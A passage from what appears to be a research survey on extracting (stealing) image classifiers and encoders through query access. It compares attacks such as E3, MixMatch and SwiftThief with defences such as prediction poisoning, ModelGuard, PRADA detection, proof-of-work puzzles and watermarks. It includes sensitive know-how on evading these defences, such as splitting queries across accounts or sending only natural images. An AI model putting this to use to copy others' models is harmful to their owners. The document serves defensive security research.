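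An attacker with poorly matched images also has trouble estimating the copy's accuracy. After 45,000 queries, the copy trained on generated images classified 95.08% of the attacker's generated validation images correctly, 18 points above its accuracy on real images. With CINIC-10, validation underestimated the copy's accuracy, giving 71.02% compared with 89.43% on the test images.

Because of such differences, Oliynyk and colleagues compare attacks only when the attackers start with the same knowledge. In *I Stolenly Swear*, they also ask researchers to report accuracy and fidelity, and ideally to count the answers used for validation in the query budget. Only 18 of the 47 papers they reviewed gave the copy's starting weights, and only 7 gave the victim's.

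Their framework measures efficiency by queries and doesn't count the unqueried pool, which is a gap for self-supervised attacks. *Attackers Can Do Better* compares its own attack, which reached 84.51% using 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, to MixMatch, which reached 90.63%. The paper notes that MixMatch received probabilities instead of top classes, but doesn't mention that MixMatch also used 49,000 extra images. The extra images matter more, since the plain attack by Jagielski and colleagues also received probabilities and reached only 73.47%.

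### Attacks without natural images

Some attackers generate their query images instead of collecting them. DFME, a well-known example, trains a generator to produce images on which the victim and the copy disagree, and typically uses about 20 million queries. Shafran and colleagues see this as further support for their argument, because the attacker makes up for the missing data with extra queries.

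E3 uses real public photographs, which the attacker selects by class name without querying the victim. A language model turns the names of the victim's classes and of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into vectors, and the attacker draws more images from the ImageNet classes whose names are most similar to the victim's. For example, if the victim recognises cats, the attacker will query it with many pictures of tabbies and few of teapots.

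Zhu and colleagues compared E3 with five other attacks on ResNet-18 victims, whose accuracy was 94.97% on CIFAR-10 and 77.33% on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, generated images | 20 million | 40.61% | 7.27% |
| IDEAL, generated images | 250,000–300,000 | 65.22% | 19.13% |
| CloudLeak, altered photographs | 500,000 | 87.65% | 53.89% |
| SPSG, altered photographs | 5 million | 88.07% | 62.37% |
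| Marich, selected photographs | 100,000 | 90.66% | 69.49% |
| E3 | 100,000 | 94.37% | 72.31% |

E3 also ran in a fifth of DFME's time. But the accuracy reported for DFME is suspiciously low, since Shafran and colleagues found that it worked well with 20 million queries. Oliynyk and colleagues list several attacks that reached 88% to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million generated images. E3 roughly matched the best of these with 200 times fewer queries.

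These results do not show that E3 would work on digits or satellite images, for which ImageNet has few similar classes. After the attack, E3 also adjusts the copy's classification head, using unlabelled images from the victim's task that the copy is given in use. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.02 points, though it does not change the encoder.

An attacker could also use generated images as an unqueried pool, since generating them requires no answers from the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues instead query the victim on every generated image they train on. Their attack is "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker sends the victim no real photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on real photographs, and the ResNet-18 copy started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

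### What one attack costs

Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of extraction with the cost of labelling. At 2024 prices, having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. An attack that uses 20 million queries would cost less than Amazon's labellers only if each query cost under $0.00012. With 3,000 queries, each could cost up to 80 cents. The 80-cent limit assumes that 3,000 queries are enough, but in their own experiment 5,000 queries produced a copy 16 points worse than the victim.

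Their formula charges for collecting and labelling each queried image. An attack with self-supervised training also needs unqueried images and more computing, so its cost is

$$\text{Cost} = q\,p + N\,c + G$$

where $q$ is the number of queries, $p$ the price of an answer, $N$ the size of the pool, $c$ the cost of collecting an image, and $G$ the cost of computing. The table applies this to a CIFAR-10 attack like Genç's, with 4,000 queries and contrastive pretraining on 50,000 images.

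| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 answers | $1.50 per 1,000, quoted by Jagielski and colleagues in 2019 | $6 |
| 50,000 images | Free from the web, as Shafran and colleagues assumed in 2024 | $0 |
| Pretraining | Estimate by Sha and colleagues in 2022 for training an encoder from scratch | $59 |
| Total | | $65 |

The pretraining figure is for a different encoder, so the total is only a rough guide. Genç's copies reached 91% to 92% accuracy. For about the same money, an attacker could skip pretraining and buy 45,000 answers for $67.50. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a small network trained from scratch on that many answers reached 90.45%. Starting from public ImageNet weights was much cheaper, since a copy reached 92.01% with 10,000 answers, which cost $15. The victim models and networks differed between these results, and the $67.50 and $15 leave out the cost of ordinary training.

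Using unqueried images can save at most the price of querying them, $(N - q)\,p$. Here that is $69, barely more than the cost of pretraining. If a specialised medical service charged a dollar per answer, the saving on the same 46,000 images could reach $46,000. A limit on queries can matter more than the price. At 1,000 queries a day, sending the whole pool would take 50 days, while sending only $q$ images would take four.

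## Defences that change or restrict the answers

A company can make its model harder to copy by returning less of each answer or slightly changing it. When the attacker also trains on a self-supervised task, these defences affect $L_{\text{answers}}$, the part of the loss that uses the victim's answers, but not the self-supervised loss or any pretraining.

The self-supervised objective could make the attack harder to stop, because the encoder learns partly from a source the company cannot distort. But it could also make the attack more fragile, because an attacker who sends few queries depends more on each answer. If the errors in the answers point in random directions, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so it is about 14 times larger with 250 answers than with 50,000. In a rotation attack, the class head learns only from the answers. An attacker who guesses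 labels for the unqueried images may also spread a false answer to similar images. Tests with 30,000 queries give some support to the idea that unqueried images protect the attacker. Nobody seems to have tested whether distorted answers do more damage when the attacker has only a few.

### Returning less of the answer

The mildest restrictions are to round the probabilities or return only the highest ones. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reports that OpenAI returned the top 2% of its probabilities and AI21 Studio the top 0.03%. On ImageNet, returning five probabilities out of 1,000 barely affected the copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained without rotation. In *ModelGuard* (2024), Tang, Dai and colleagues rounded the probabilities to one decimal place, which lowered the accuracy of a plain copy from 87.32% to 86.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.28% to 63.27%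 on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

Returning only the top class has a larger effect, especially when there are many similar classes. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) found that with 50,000 queries, this defence lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 23.4 points on CUB200, a dataset of bird species. The defence hides the scores of the runner-up classes, which show which species look alike.

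Returning only the top class does not seem to stop an attacker who has a good pool of unlabelled images. Genç's victim model was restricted in this way, and the copy still reached 86.00% on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries. The restriction also removes the confidence scores that honest users might use to decide which answers a person should check.

### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy and colleagues proposed a defence called maximizing angular deviation (MAD), which still returns probabilities but makes them misleading to train on. It chooses false probabilities that turn the copy's training step as far as possible from its true direction.

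Write $v$ for the victim's true answer and $\tilde v$ for the answer it returns. Let $G$ be a matrix whose row $k$ shows how the logarithm of the copy's probability for class $k$ changes with each of the copy's weights. Training on $v$ moves the weights in the direction $G^\top v$, so the defence solves

$$\max_{\tilde v}\;\left\lVert \frac{G^\top \tilde v}{\lVert G^\top \tilde v\rVert} - \frac{G^\top v}{\lVert G^\top v\rVert} \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |\tilde v_k - v_k| \le \epsilon$$

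where $\tilde v$ must also be a valid set of probabilities. The quantity to maximise equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The limit $\epsilon$ can be at most 2, and a limit of 0.5 lets the defence move a quarter of the probability from some classes to others.

The company does not know the copy's weights, so it computes $G$ from a stand-in network with random weights. From the answers that give one class all the probability, the defence picks the one that changes the step's direction the most and blends as much of it into the true answer as the limit allows.

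For the cat picture from the first section, the true answer is 0.70 cat, 0.25 dog and 0.05 truck, and the half-trained copy gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. For simplicity, we measure the angle at the copy's raw outputs instead of across all its weights. The answer "truck" then turns the step furthest, and with a limit of 0.5 the blend is 26% truck. The victim returns 0.52 cat, 0.18 dog and 0.30 truck.

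| Answer used for training | Derivatives for cat, dog, truck | Angle from the true step |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | −0.20, 0.05, 0.15 | 0° |
| Distorted probabilities | −0.02, 0.12, −0.10 | 99° |
| Top class of the distorted answer | −0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 23° |

A training step raises the outputs with negative derivatives, so training on the distorted answer makes the copy more likely to classify the cat as a truck and barely more likely to classify it as a cat. But the distorted answer's top class is still "cat", so an attacker who ignores the probabilities and trains only on the top class gets a step close to the one the undistorted answer would produce. That attacker doesn't learn that "dog" was the next most likely class.

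In this example, a limit above about 0.75 would allow the distortion to make "truck" more probable than "cat". The distortion would then mislead the hard-label attacker too, but honest users would get the wrong class. If the victim model assigns a probability of 1 to one class, the limit must exceed 1 before the top class can change.

### How well poisoning worked

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks, each using 50,000 queries. The strongest attack was Knockoff Nets, which queries the victim with natural photographs. On handwritten digits, the defence cut the copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the victim's by less than one point. On CUB200, a dataset of bird photographs, it cut the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's by two points. The CUB200 copy had started from pretrained weights, so pretraining alone does not protect an attacker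 from this defence.

In practice, the change in direction is usually smaller than in the example. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of about 1, the average angle was 24.9°, even when the defence used the copy's exact weights.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried several ways to get around the defence and found that training only on the top class worked best. When they required the defence to keep the victim's top class, an attacker using this method recovered, at best, all of the lost accuracy. Without that requirement, the attacker's copy was still 9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than with no defence.

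The 9-point loss may depend on the attacker sending unrelated photographs. The victim model probably assigns lower confidence to such images, so the same distortion changes its top class more often. An attacker with an image pool like the one in the MixMatch experiments would send images that the victim classifies with high confidence, and would probably lose fewer points.

### Gradient redirection

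Mazeika and colleagues made the defence cheaper and more flexible by choosing a fixed direction $z$ in which to push the copy's weights:

$$\max_{\tilde v}\; \langle G^\top \tilde v,\, z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |\tilde v_k - v_k| \le \epsilon$$

Each class's entry in $Gz$ measures how far probability on that class pushes the copy towards $z$. Mazeika and colleagues prove that the best answer comes from moving probability from the classes with the lowest entries to the class with the highest, until the change reaches the limit.

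In the cat example, suppose $z$ points directly away from the true step. "Truck" then has the highest value and "cat" the lowest, so the defence moves 0.25 from "cat" to "truck" and returns 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. This turns the step by 136°, compared with 99° for MAD at the same limit.

MAD needs a separate calculation for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of classes. Gradient redirection finds all the values at once, with roughly three extra runs of the stand-in network per query.

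The full defence, GRAD², pushes every weight of the copy upwards on every query, because pushes in different directions would partly cancel out. Its stand-in network is also more realistic than MAD's, because Mazeika and colleagues trained it on the attacker's own queries, but to do this they assumed that all the queries arrive in one batch. A real service has to answer the first query before the last one arrives, and its operator does not know which customers are attackers.

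The table shows the accuracy of plain copies when the attacker queried the victim with ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. "One point" means the defence was set to a strength that lowered the victim's accuracy by one point. The last two columns instead use a fixed average distortion, measured the same way as $\epsilon$.

| Victim | No defence | MAD, one point | GRAD², one point | GRAD², distortion 0.1 | GRAD², distortion 0.5 |
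|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.6% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 57.0% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 55.9% |
| CUB200 | 59.7% | 50.4% | 45.9% | 58.2% | 44.4% |

GRAD² clearly beat MAD on two of the three tasks. But a distortion of 0.1, which most users would probably tolerate, lowered the attacker's score by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. The company has to change its probabilities a lot to get substantial protection.

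Mazeika and colleagues also tested attackers who used only the top class of each distorted answer. Copies trained this way were worse than copies trained on the probabilities when the distortion was small, but better when it was large. An attacker who could tell whether the distortion was small or large would choose the training method that worked better.

### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues required their defence never to change the top class, so the victim model's accuracy stays the same. But an attacker can always ignore the probabilities and use only the top class, so no defence with this constraint can protect a model better than returning the top class alone.

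The first version, ModelGuard-W, needs no stand-in network. It makes the returned answer as unlikely as possible according to the true one:

$$\max_{\tilde v}\; -\sum_k \tilde v_k \log v_k$$

subject to the distortion limit and the rule about the top class. This moves probability to the classes that the victim considers least likely. With a limit of 1, the value in most of their tests, the cat picture's answer would become half cat and half truck, with cat barely ahead and nothing for dog.

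Attacks built to undo distortion exist, and Tang and colleagues designed the second version, ModelGuard-S, to resist them. It gives many different true answers the same returned answer, so the attacker cannot tell which was the true one. If $\hat v$ is the attacker's reconstruction of $N$ answers with $K$ classes each, its expected squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat v - v\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NK}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NK}\,h(v \mid \tilde v)\right)$$

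Here $v$ stands for all $N$ true answers together, $\tilde v$ for all $N$ returned answers, and $h(v \mid \tilde v)$ is the uncertainty about $v$ that remains after seeing $\tilde v$. The greater this uncertainty, the less accurate even the best reconstruction can be.

The victim keeps a list of past answers for each top class and returns the first one that is within the limit of the new answer. If none is close enough, it returns the new answer unchanged and adds it to the end of the list. Suppose the cat list contains one answer, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and the limit is 0.5. A new answer of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) is 0.40 away, so the user receives the stored answer. A new answer of (0.55, 0.10, 0.35) is 0.60 away, so the victim returns it and adds it to the list. The victim always searches the list in the same order so that the same image always gets the same answer. A change in the answer would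 reveal something about the true probabilities.

The table gives the accuracy of the best copy from any attack that Tang and colleagues tried. In these tests, MAD also had to leave the top class unchanged.

| Defence | Caltech256 objects | CUB200 birds | CIFAR-100 | Largest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 0 |
| Rounding | 81.76% | 66.33% | 64.83% | 1.0 |
| MAD | 82.80% | 71.16% | 65.25% | 1.0 |
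| ModelGuard-W | 80.83% | 67.69% | 62.54% | 1.0 |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.17% | 55.56% | 59.74% | 1.0 |
| Top class only | 75.81% | 53.33% | 61.19% | 2.0 |

MAD gave almost no protection against the best attack. ModelGuard-S protected about as well as returning only the top class, while distorting the answers at most half as much. On CUB200, it reduced the best copy's fidelity from 79.67% to 59.27%.

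ModelGuard-S cannot be a stronger defence than returning only the top class, because an attacker could discard its probabilities and repeat the best attack on top classes. It appears slightly better on Caltech256 and CIFAR-100, but Tang and colleagues did not test that attack against it. Its advantage is that honest users still get some information about the other classes, although up to half the probability in an answer may be assigned to the wrong classes.

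### Defences that depend on the attacker's images

Another defence gives false answers only to suspicious queries. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa, 2019) assumes that attackers send images unlike the victim's training data. Giving wrong answers to such images reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.5%.

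The assumption fails when the attacker's pool resembles the victim's data, as it does in most successful self-supervised attacks. Mazeika and colleagues tested this defence on CUB200, where it lowered the victim's accuracy by one point. It lowered the accuracy of a copy trained with unrelated photographs by 23.4 points, but lowered it by only 13.5 points for a copy trained with ImageNet photographs chosen to match the birds in CUB200.

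Newer work focuses on other attackers or on theory. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use deceptive answers against attackers who have no real images. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses how much usefulness a company must give up to protect its model against four learning algorithms, including neural networks. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) builds the defence into the victim's weights, partly because distorting answers without changing the top class fails against hard-label attackers. Nobody seems to have tested an answer-changing defence from 2025 or 2026 against an attacker with a self-supervised loss.

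### The rotation loss against distorted answers

Tang and colleagues tested rotation most directly, by including an attack with a rotation loss. The table gives the copy's accuracy after 50,000 queries, first without rotation and then with it. The last column gives the average effect of adding rotation, in points.

| Answers | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
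| True probabilities | 83.00 / 81.22 | 71.28 / 66.21 | 65.96 / 62.82 | 87.32 / 85.99 | −2.8 |
| Rounded | 79.53 / 78.33 | 63.27 / 56.16 | 63.59 / 60.62 | 86.91 / 85.49 | −3.2 |
| Top class only | 72.47 / 72.67 | 49.10 / 45.58 | 55.54 / 55.37 | 83.51 / 83.72 | −0.8 |
| MAD | 66.20 / 61.83 | 49.90 / 43.46 | 59.37 / 54.29 | 83.61 / 80.72 | −4.7 |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02 / 52.25 | 32.14 / 25.16 | 53.09 / 48.16 | 75.06 / 71.23 | −4.9 |
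| ModelGuard-S | 71.72 / 70.59 | 52.97 / 48.03 | 57.52 / 54.51 | 84.11 / 82.80 | −2.6 |

The rotation loss made the copy worse in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the two gains were only about 0.2 points. It did the most harm under MAD and ModelGuard-W, the defences that make answers misleading, and the least when the victim returned only its top class. These results show no sign that a rotation loss protects the attacker from distortion.

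However, rotation also reduced accuracy when there was no defence, so it may have suited these copies poorly. The copies for the first two tasks were 50-layer networks, which had gained little from rotation on ImageNet without careful tuning. If Tang and colleagues computed the rotation loss only on the 50,000 queried images, their attacker also lacked the unqueried images that normally provide much of the benefit.

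The table also shows when an attacker benefits from discarding the probabilities. On Caltech256, a plain attacker facing ModelGuard-W would gain 16 points by using only the top class, while on CIFAR-100 an attacker facing MAD would lose almost 4.

### SwiftThief against poisoning and hard labels

Lee and colleagues also ran SwiftThief and the six competing attacks against victims that used prediction poisoning, again with 30,000 queries and unrelated photographs. The table gives the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their average accuracy over all five tasks.

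| Attack | Trains on unqueried images | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, poisoned | Average, undefended | Average, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | no | 56.12% | 41.00% | 68.8% | 56.6% |
| ActiveThief | no | 59.92% | 40.02% | 72.2% | 62.6% |
| InverseNet | no | 61.06% | 46.39% | 70.7% | 59.3% |
| MixMatch | yes | 71.26% | 65.90% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| MExMI | yes | 71.83% | 66.77% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
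| Contrastive pretraining | yes | 73.68% | 68.21% | 65.0% | 59.0% |
| SwiftThief | yes | 79.73% | 69.12% | 88.1% | 83.4% |

On average, attacks that train on unqueried images lost 5 to 6 points under poisoning, while the others lost 10 to 12. This is the best evidence that unqueried images make an attack harder to disrupt. MixMatch, which uses guessed labels, lost about as little as contrastive pretraining, so the benefit is not specific to self-supervised tasks.

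The pattern varies between tasks. On satellite images, contrastive pretraining lost 8.7 points and ActiveThief only 1.3. On CIFAR-10, SwiftThief lost 10.6 points, about twice as many as the other attacks that use unqueried images, and ended less than a point ahead of contrastive pretraining. A likely reason is that SwiftThief also uses the victim's answers in its contrastive training, so false answers affect more of what the encoder learns. Lee and colleagues did not test this by repeating their comparison of SwiftThief's parts under poisoning. They also did not report the distortion limit or how much accuracy the victim lost, so the defence may have been weak.

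Returning only the top class (a hard label) hurt SwiftThief far more. The table compares SwiftThief with the best competing attack on each task when both received only hard labels.

| Task | SwiftThief, all probabilities | SwiftThief, poisoned | SwiftThief, hard labels | Best rival, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.51% | 94.76% | 80.87% | 59.33% |
| SVHN house numbers | 88.26% | 84.24% | 76.61% | 70.70% |
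| Traffic signs | 94.20% | 89.55% | 77.61% | 67.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.73% | 69.12% | 67.70% | 66.56% |
| Satellite images | 82.78% | 79.26% | 70.37% | 63.33% |

SwiftThief lost 13.5 points on average with hard labels, compared with 4.7 with poisoning. At this level of distortion, an attacker using SwiftThief would therefore do better to keep the false probabilities, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had found it best to discard them. On every task, SwiftThief also lost more from hard labels than the best rival did, but this comparison favours the rivals because Lee and colleagues chose them for doing well with hard labels.

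These tests all used far more queries than the attacks in which unqueried images helped most. Nobody seems to have tested prediction poisoning, gradient redirection or ModelGuard against a copy trained on only 250 answers, as in the smallest MixMatch attack on CIFAR-10. MAD without the rule about the top class would be the most informative defence to test, because it could return the wrong top class and the attacker would have only about 25 answers per class.

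## Defences that detect, slow down or prove extraction

A company can also leave its model's answers unchanged and monitor each customer's queries, or look for stolen copies afterwards. Monitoring works best when an attacker must send many inputs or unusual ones. But an attacker who uses a self-supervised task may need to send only 250 to 4,000 ordinary photographs, chosen from a larger pool before the first query. The service never receives the rest of the pool.

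### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that measures how far apart queries are instead of judging each one alone. For each new image, the service computes the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same customer that the victim model put in the same class. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. To save memory, the service leaves out earlier images that lay unusually close to others.

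Once a customer has produced more than 100 distances, the service discards outliers and checks whether the rest follow a bell curve, using the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ distances, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the $a_i$ are constants derived from the normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve, and the service raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

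The idea suits the attacks of the time, which started with a few natural images and altered them to make the other queries. One attack changes every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, this puts each altered image at a distance of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from its original. Hundreds of such queries therefore produce a spike in the distances near 2.8 instead of a bell curve.

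The table shows how many queries each attack made before the alarm, with thresholds that gave no false alarms.

| How the attacker makes queries | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Alters images away from their current class | 120 | 430 |
| Alters images towards a random class | 130 | missed |
| Alters colours | not run | 550 |
| Random pixels, then points near class boundaries | 5,560 | 5,020 |

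Most alarms came soon after the attacker changed the type of query. The first three attacks sent natural images for the first 100 queries on digits and the first 430 on traffic signs, and the fourth sent random pixels for the first 5,000. An attacker who sends only natural images never makes such a change.

The false-alarm test is more informative about self-supervised attacks than the detection test. To simulate honest customers, Juuti and colleagues drew 6,000 images at random from a dataset, such as the digit test set, and sent them to the victim. An attacker using MixMatch also draws images at random from a pool of this kind. If the detector raises no alarm for the simulated customers, it should raise none for this attacker either.

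Jagielski and colleagues reached the same conclusion without running a detector. They wrote that non-adaptive attacks, which do not use earlier answers to choose later queries, bypass detection based on query patterns. These attacks include plain extraction and MixMatch. SwiftThief does use earlier answers, so it might be easier to detect. But it picks images by their features, whereas PRADA compares pixels, and two photographs with similar features can differ in almost every pixel.

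A stricter threshold would not help much. It caught the attack that the detector had missed on traffic signs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases, but it also raised many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive photographs of the same sign. Attackers who alter images can also hide the spike by sending useless queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated, as a lower bound, that this would take three to ten useless queries for every query in the attack. Splitting the queries among enough accounts also defeats the detector.

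Other detectors look for unfamiliar images instead of unusual distances. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* describes one, VarDetect, which assumes that an attacker's queries differ markedly from the victim's usual inputs. Like the defence that gives false answers to unfamiliar images, it is weak if the attacker's pool resembles the victim's training data.

Even a working detector would have little time to stop an attack. Oliynyk and colleagues point out in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* that detection alone does not protect a model. The company still has to act, such as by blocking the customer or returning the second or third most likely class. PRADA needs 101 distances, and the first image in each class gives none, so with ten classes it cannot raise an alarm before the 111th query. By then, an attacker limited to 250 queries has 44% of the answers.

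### Making customers compute for their answers

Calibrated proof of work gives every customer the true answer, but a suspicious customer has to do more computing before reading it. The customer's computer receives a string and has to find a suffix that makes the hash of the combined string begin with a set number of zero bits. A hash function turns any text into bits that look random, so the only method is trial and error. Getting $k$ zeros takes $2^k$ tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The service can check the result with a single hash.

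To set $k$, the service estimates how much each answer reveals about the victim's training data. It trains between 50 and 250 further networks on that data, which vote on the class of each query. The more they agree, the lower the estimate. The service adds up the estimates for each customer and compares the total with the one expected from an honest customer after the same number of queries. The computing time it demands rises exponentially with the difference.

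MixMatch was one of eight attacks in the main tests. The table compares it with Knockoff Nets, the plain attack that sends unrelated photographs, and with an honest customer who sends images like the victim's training data. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the victim's answers.

| Victim | Customer | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
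| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| SVHN | Honest | 24,000 | 833 s | 859 s | 95.6% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 8,000 | 278 s | 286 s | 97.2% |
| SVHN | Knockoff Nets | 24,000 | 833 s | 33,413 s | 92.5% |

The MixMatch attacker made the most accurate copy but waited hardly longer than usual, because its queries matched the defence's definition of an honest customer. The defence defines an honest customer as someone who sends randomly chosen images from the same kind of data as the victim's.

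The results are similar for smaller query budgets, although these apparently use a slightly different estimate of the cost. With 250, 1,000 or 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the puzzles added 18% to 24% to the MixMatch attacker's time and 18% to 22% to an honest customer's. For example, the attacker's 250 queries on CIFAR-10 took 2.24 seconds instead of 1.80.

Each attack in these tests also used only as many unqueried images as queried ones, which limited the attacker's pool. With 250 queries, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 70.4%, against 87.98% when Jagielski and colleagues used the whole training set as the pool. With 4,000 queries, it reached 89.1%, against 93.29%. The training also differed, but the smaller pool probably explains much of the gap. A larger pool would have improved the copy without making the puzzles harder, because their difficulty depends only on the images the service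 receives.

The puzzles would probably delay SwiftThief more, because it sends 30,000 unrelated ImageNet photographs. Knockoff Nets sent 24,000 such photographs to the SVHN victim, and the puzzles raised its time from 14 minutes to a little over nine hours. That delay is inconvenient, but an attacker only needs to leave one computer running overnight.

An attacker might lower the bill further by using several accounts, since the service compares each customer's total with the expected one. The paper suggests pricing each query separately to prevent this but leaves the idea to future work.

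### Watermarks that pass to the copy

A company that cannot stop the attack may still want to prove that a rival's model is a copy. A watermark is a deliberate oddity in the victim model's behaviour that only the owner knows about. The owner adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training images and trains the model to assign those images to a wrong class. A suspect model that makes the same mistake is probably a copy.

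Ordinary watermarks tend to disappear during extraction. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show this with a tiny network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it also answers "yes" whenever the second number is −1. They trained a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs, which reveal nothing about the watermark. When the second number is −1, the copy's score for "yes" is at most −0.04, just below the zero it needs, so it answers "no".

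They also found that a watermarked digit classifier used different units for marked images and for ordinary ones. An attacker who sends only ordinary images copies the second group and loses the first. Their remedy is to make the victim use the same units for both. For the marked images and the ordinary images of the class that the mark should trigger, they compute

$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; g_j=g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

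where $h_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, $g_i$ is its group (marked or ordinary), and $T$ is a temperature. Unusually, the training raises this loss. Suppose an image has one neighbour from its own group at a squared distance of 1 and one from the other group at a squared distance of 4. With $T = 1$, its loss is 0.05. If the second neighbour moves as close as the first, the loss rises to 0.69. Raising the loss therefore mixes the two groups, so that a copy that learns to recognise the ordinary images of the class tends to pick up the mark as well.

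In tests on images and spoken commands, copied models assigned the owner's chosen class to more than 38% of marked inputs on average, compared with less than 10% under the earlier method. The owner could claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after querying it fewer than 100 times. Marking reduced the original models' accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

Jia and colleagues assume an attacker that is strong in one respect, because it has the victim's training images, though not their labels. But this attacker trains the copy on the victim's outputs, and the watermark can pass to the copy only through them. In a rotation attack with 250 queries, the encoder learns mostly from unqueried photographs, which contain no triggers and involve no output from the victim. Only about 25 of the victim's outputs would concern the class that carries the watermark. MixMatch trains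 the class head on every image in the pool, but most of the labels are the copy's own predictions. Both kinds of copy would probably keep less of the watermark than 38%, and an owner who relies on a watermark should test it against them. SwiftThief may keep more, because it uses the victim's outputs to train the encoder.

A faint mark could still serve as evidence if the owner can query the suspect model freely. For example, if unrelated models assign 10% of marked images to the chosen class and the copy assigns 12%, the owner would need about 600 marked images for an even chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence.

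A watermark doesn't help against a copy that the owner never finds. A thief who sells the copy as a rival service has to let others query it, but someone who uses it to prepare an attack on the victim can keep it private.

### Traces of the victim's training data

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not require the owner to mark the model. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a classifier usually places its training images further from the boundaries between classes than other images. A copy tends to inherit this difference, so the owner compares how the suspect model behaves on the victim's private training images and on public images. A clear difference suggests that the suspect's knowledge came from the private images.

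The test detects exposure to the victim's training data, which in a self-supervised attack need not come through the victim's answers. When the attacker's pool is the victim's training set, as in the MixMatch experiments on CIFAR-10, the copy trains on those images directly, so the test might give a positive result even if the answers passed on very little. If the pool consists of fresh images, the only route is through the answers, and 250 of them probably carry only a weak trace of the training data. The test also needs training images that nobody else has used, since an independently trained model that used the same public photographs would also test positive.

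When Dziedzic and colleagues adapted the test to encoders in 2022, they found a much weaker signal than with classifiers. Encoders have no class boundaries, so the researchers compared the self-supervised loss on private and public images. They suspect that encoders overfit less because their training alters the images so heavily. If so, a classifier copy trained with contrastive losses might also show a smaller difference between private and public images than an ordinary copy. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) cites a later version of the test that can identify stolen encoders by comparing the distributions of feature vectors on training and test images.

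### Why encoders are harder to defend

Most of these defences face the same difficulty when the victim returns feature vectors. Dziedzic and colleagues examined five of them and concluded that they struggle because there are no class labels or probabilities to work with, and because each answer reveals far more than a class does. A common encoder, for example, returns 2,048 numbers per image.

Proof of work relies on votes on the class of each query, but an encoder does not output classes. Proof of work also requires a model of how honest customers behave, but people use encoders for so many tasks that almost any image could be an honest query. Detectors have the same problem. Prediction poisoning would have to harm a copied encoder without harming any classifier that a customer might build on the vectors, and the company does not know what those classifiers are. Simple random noise lowered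 a stolen encoder's performance by up to 10% and honest customers' performance by 1% to 2%, but the attacker in that test did not try to counter it.

Detection is more promising against attackers who send several altered views of one image. Dziedzic and colleagues passed each query's feature vector through the victim's projection head, which the owner had kept after training, and looked for nearly identical outputs. This could expose Cont-Steal, but not StolenEncoder or the single-view version of RDA, which send each image only once.

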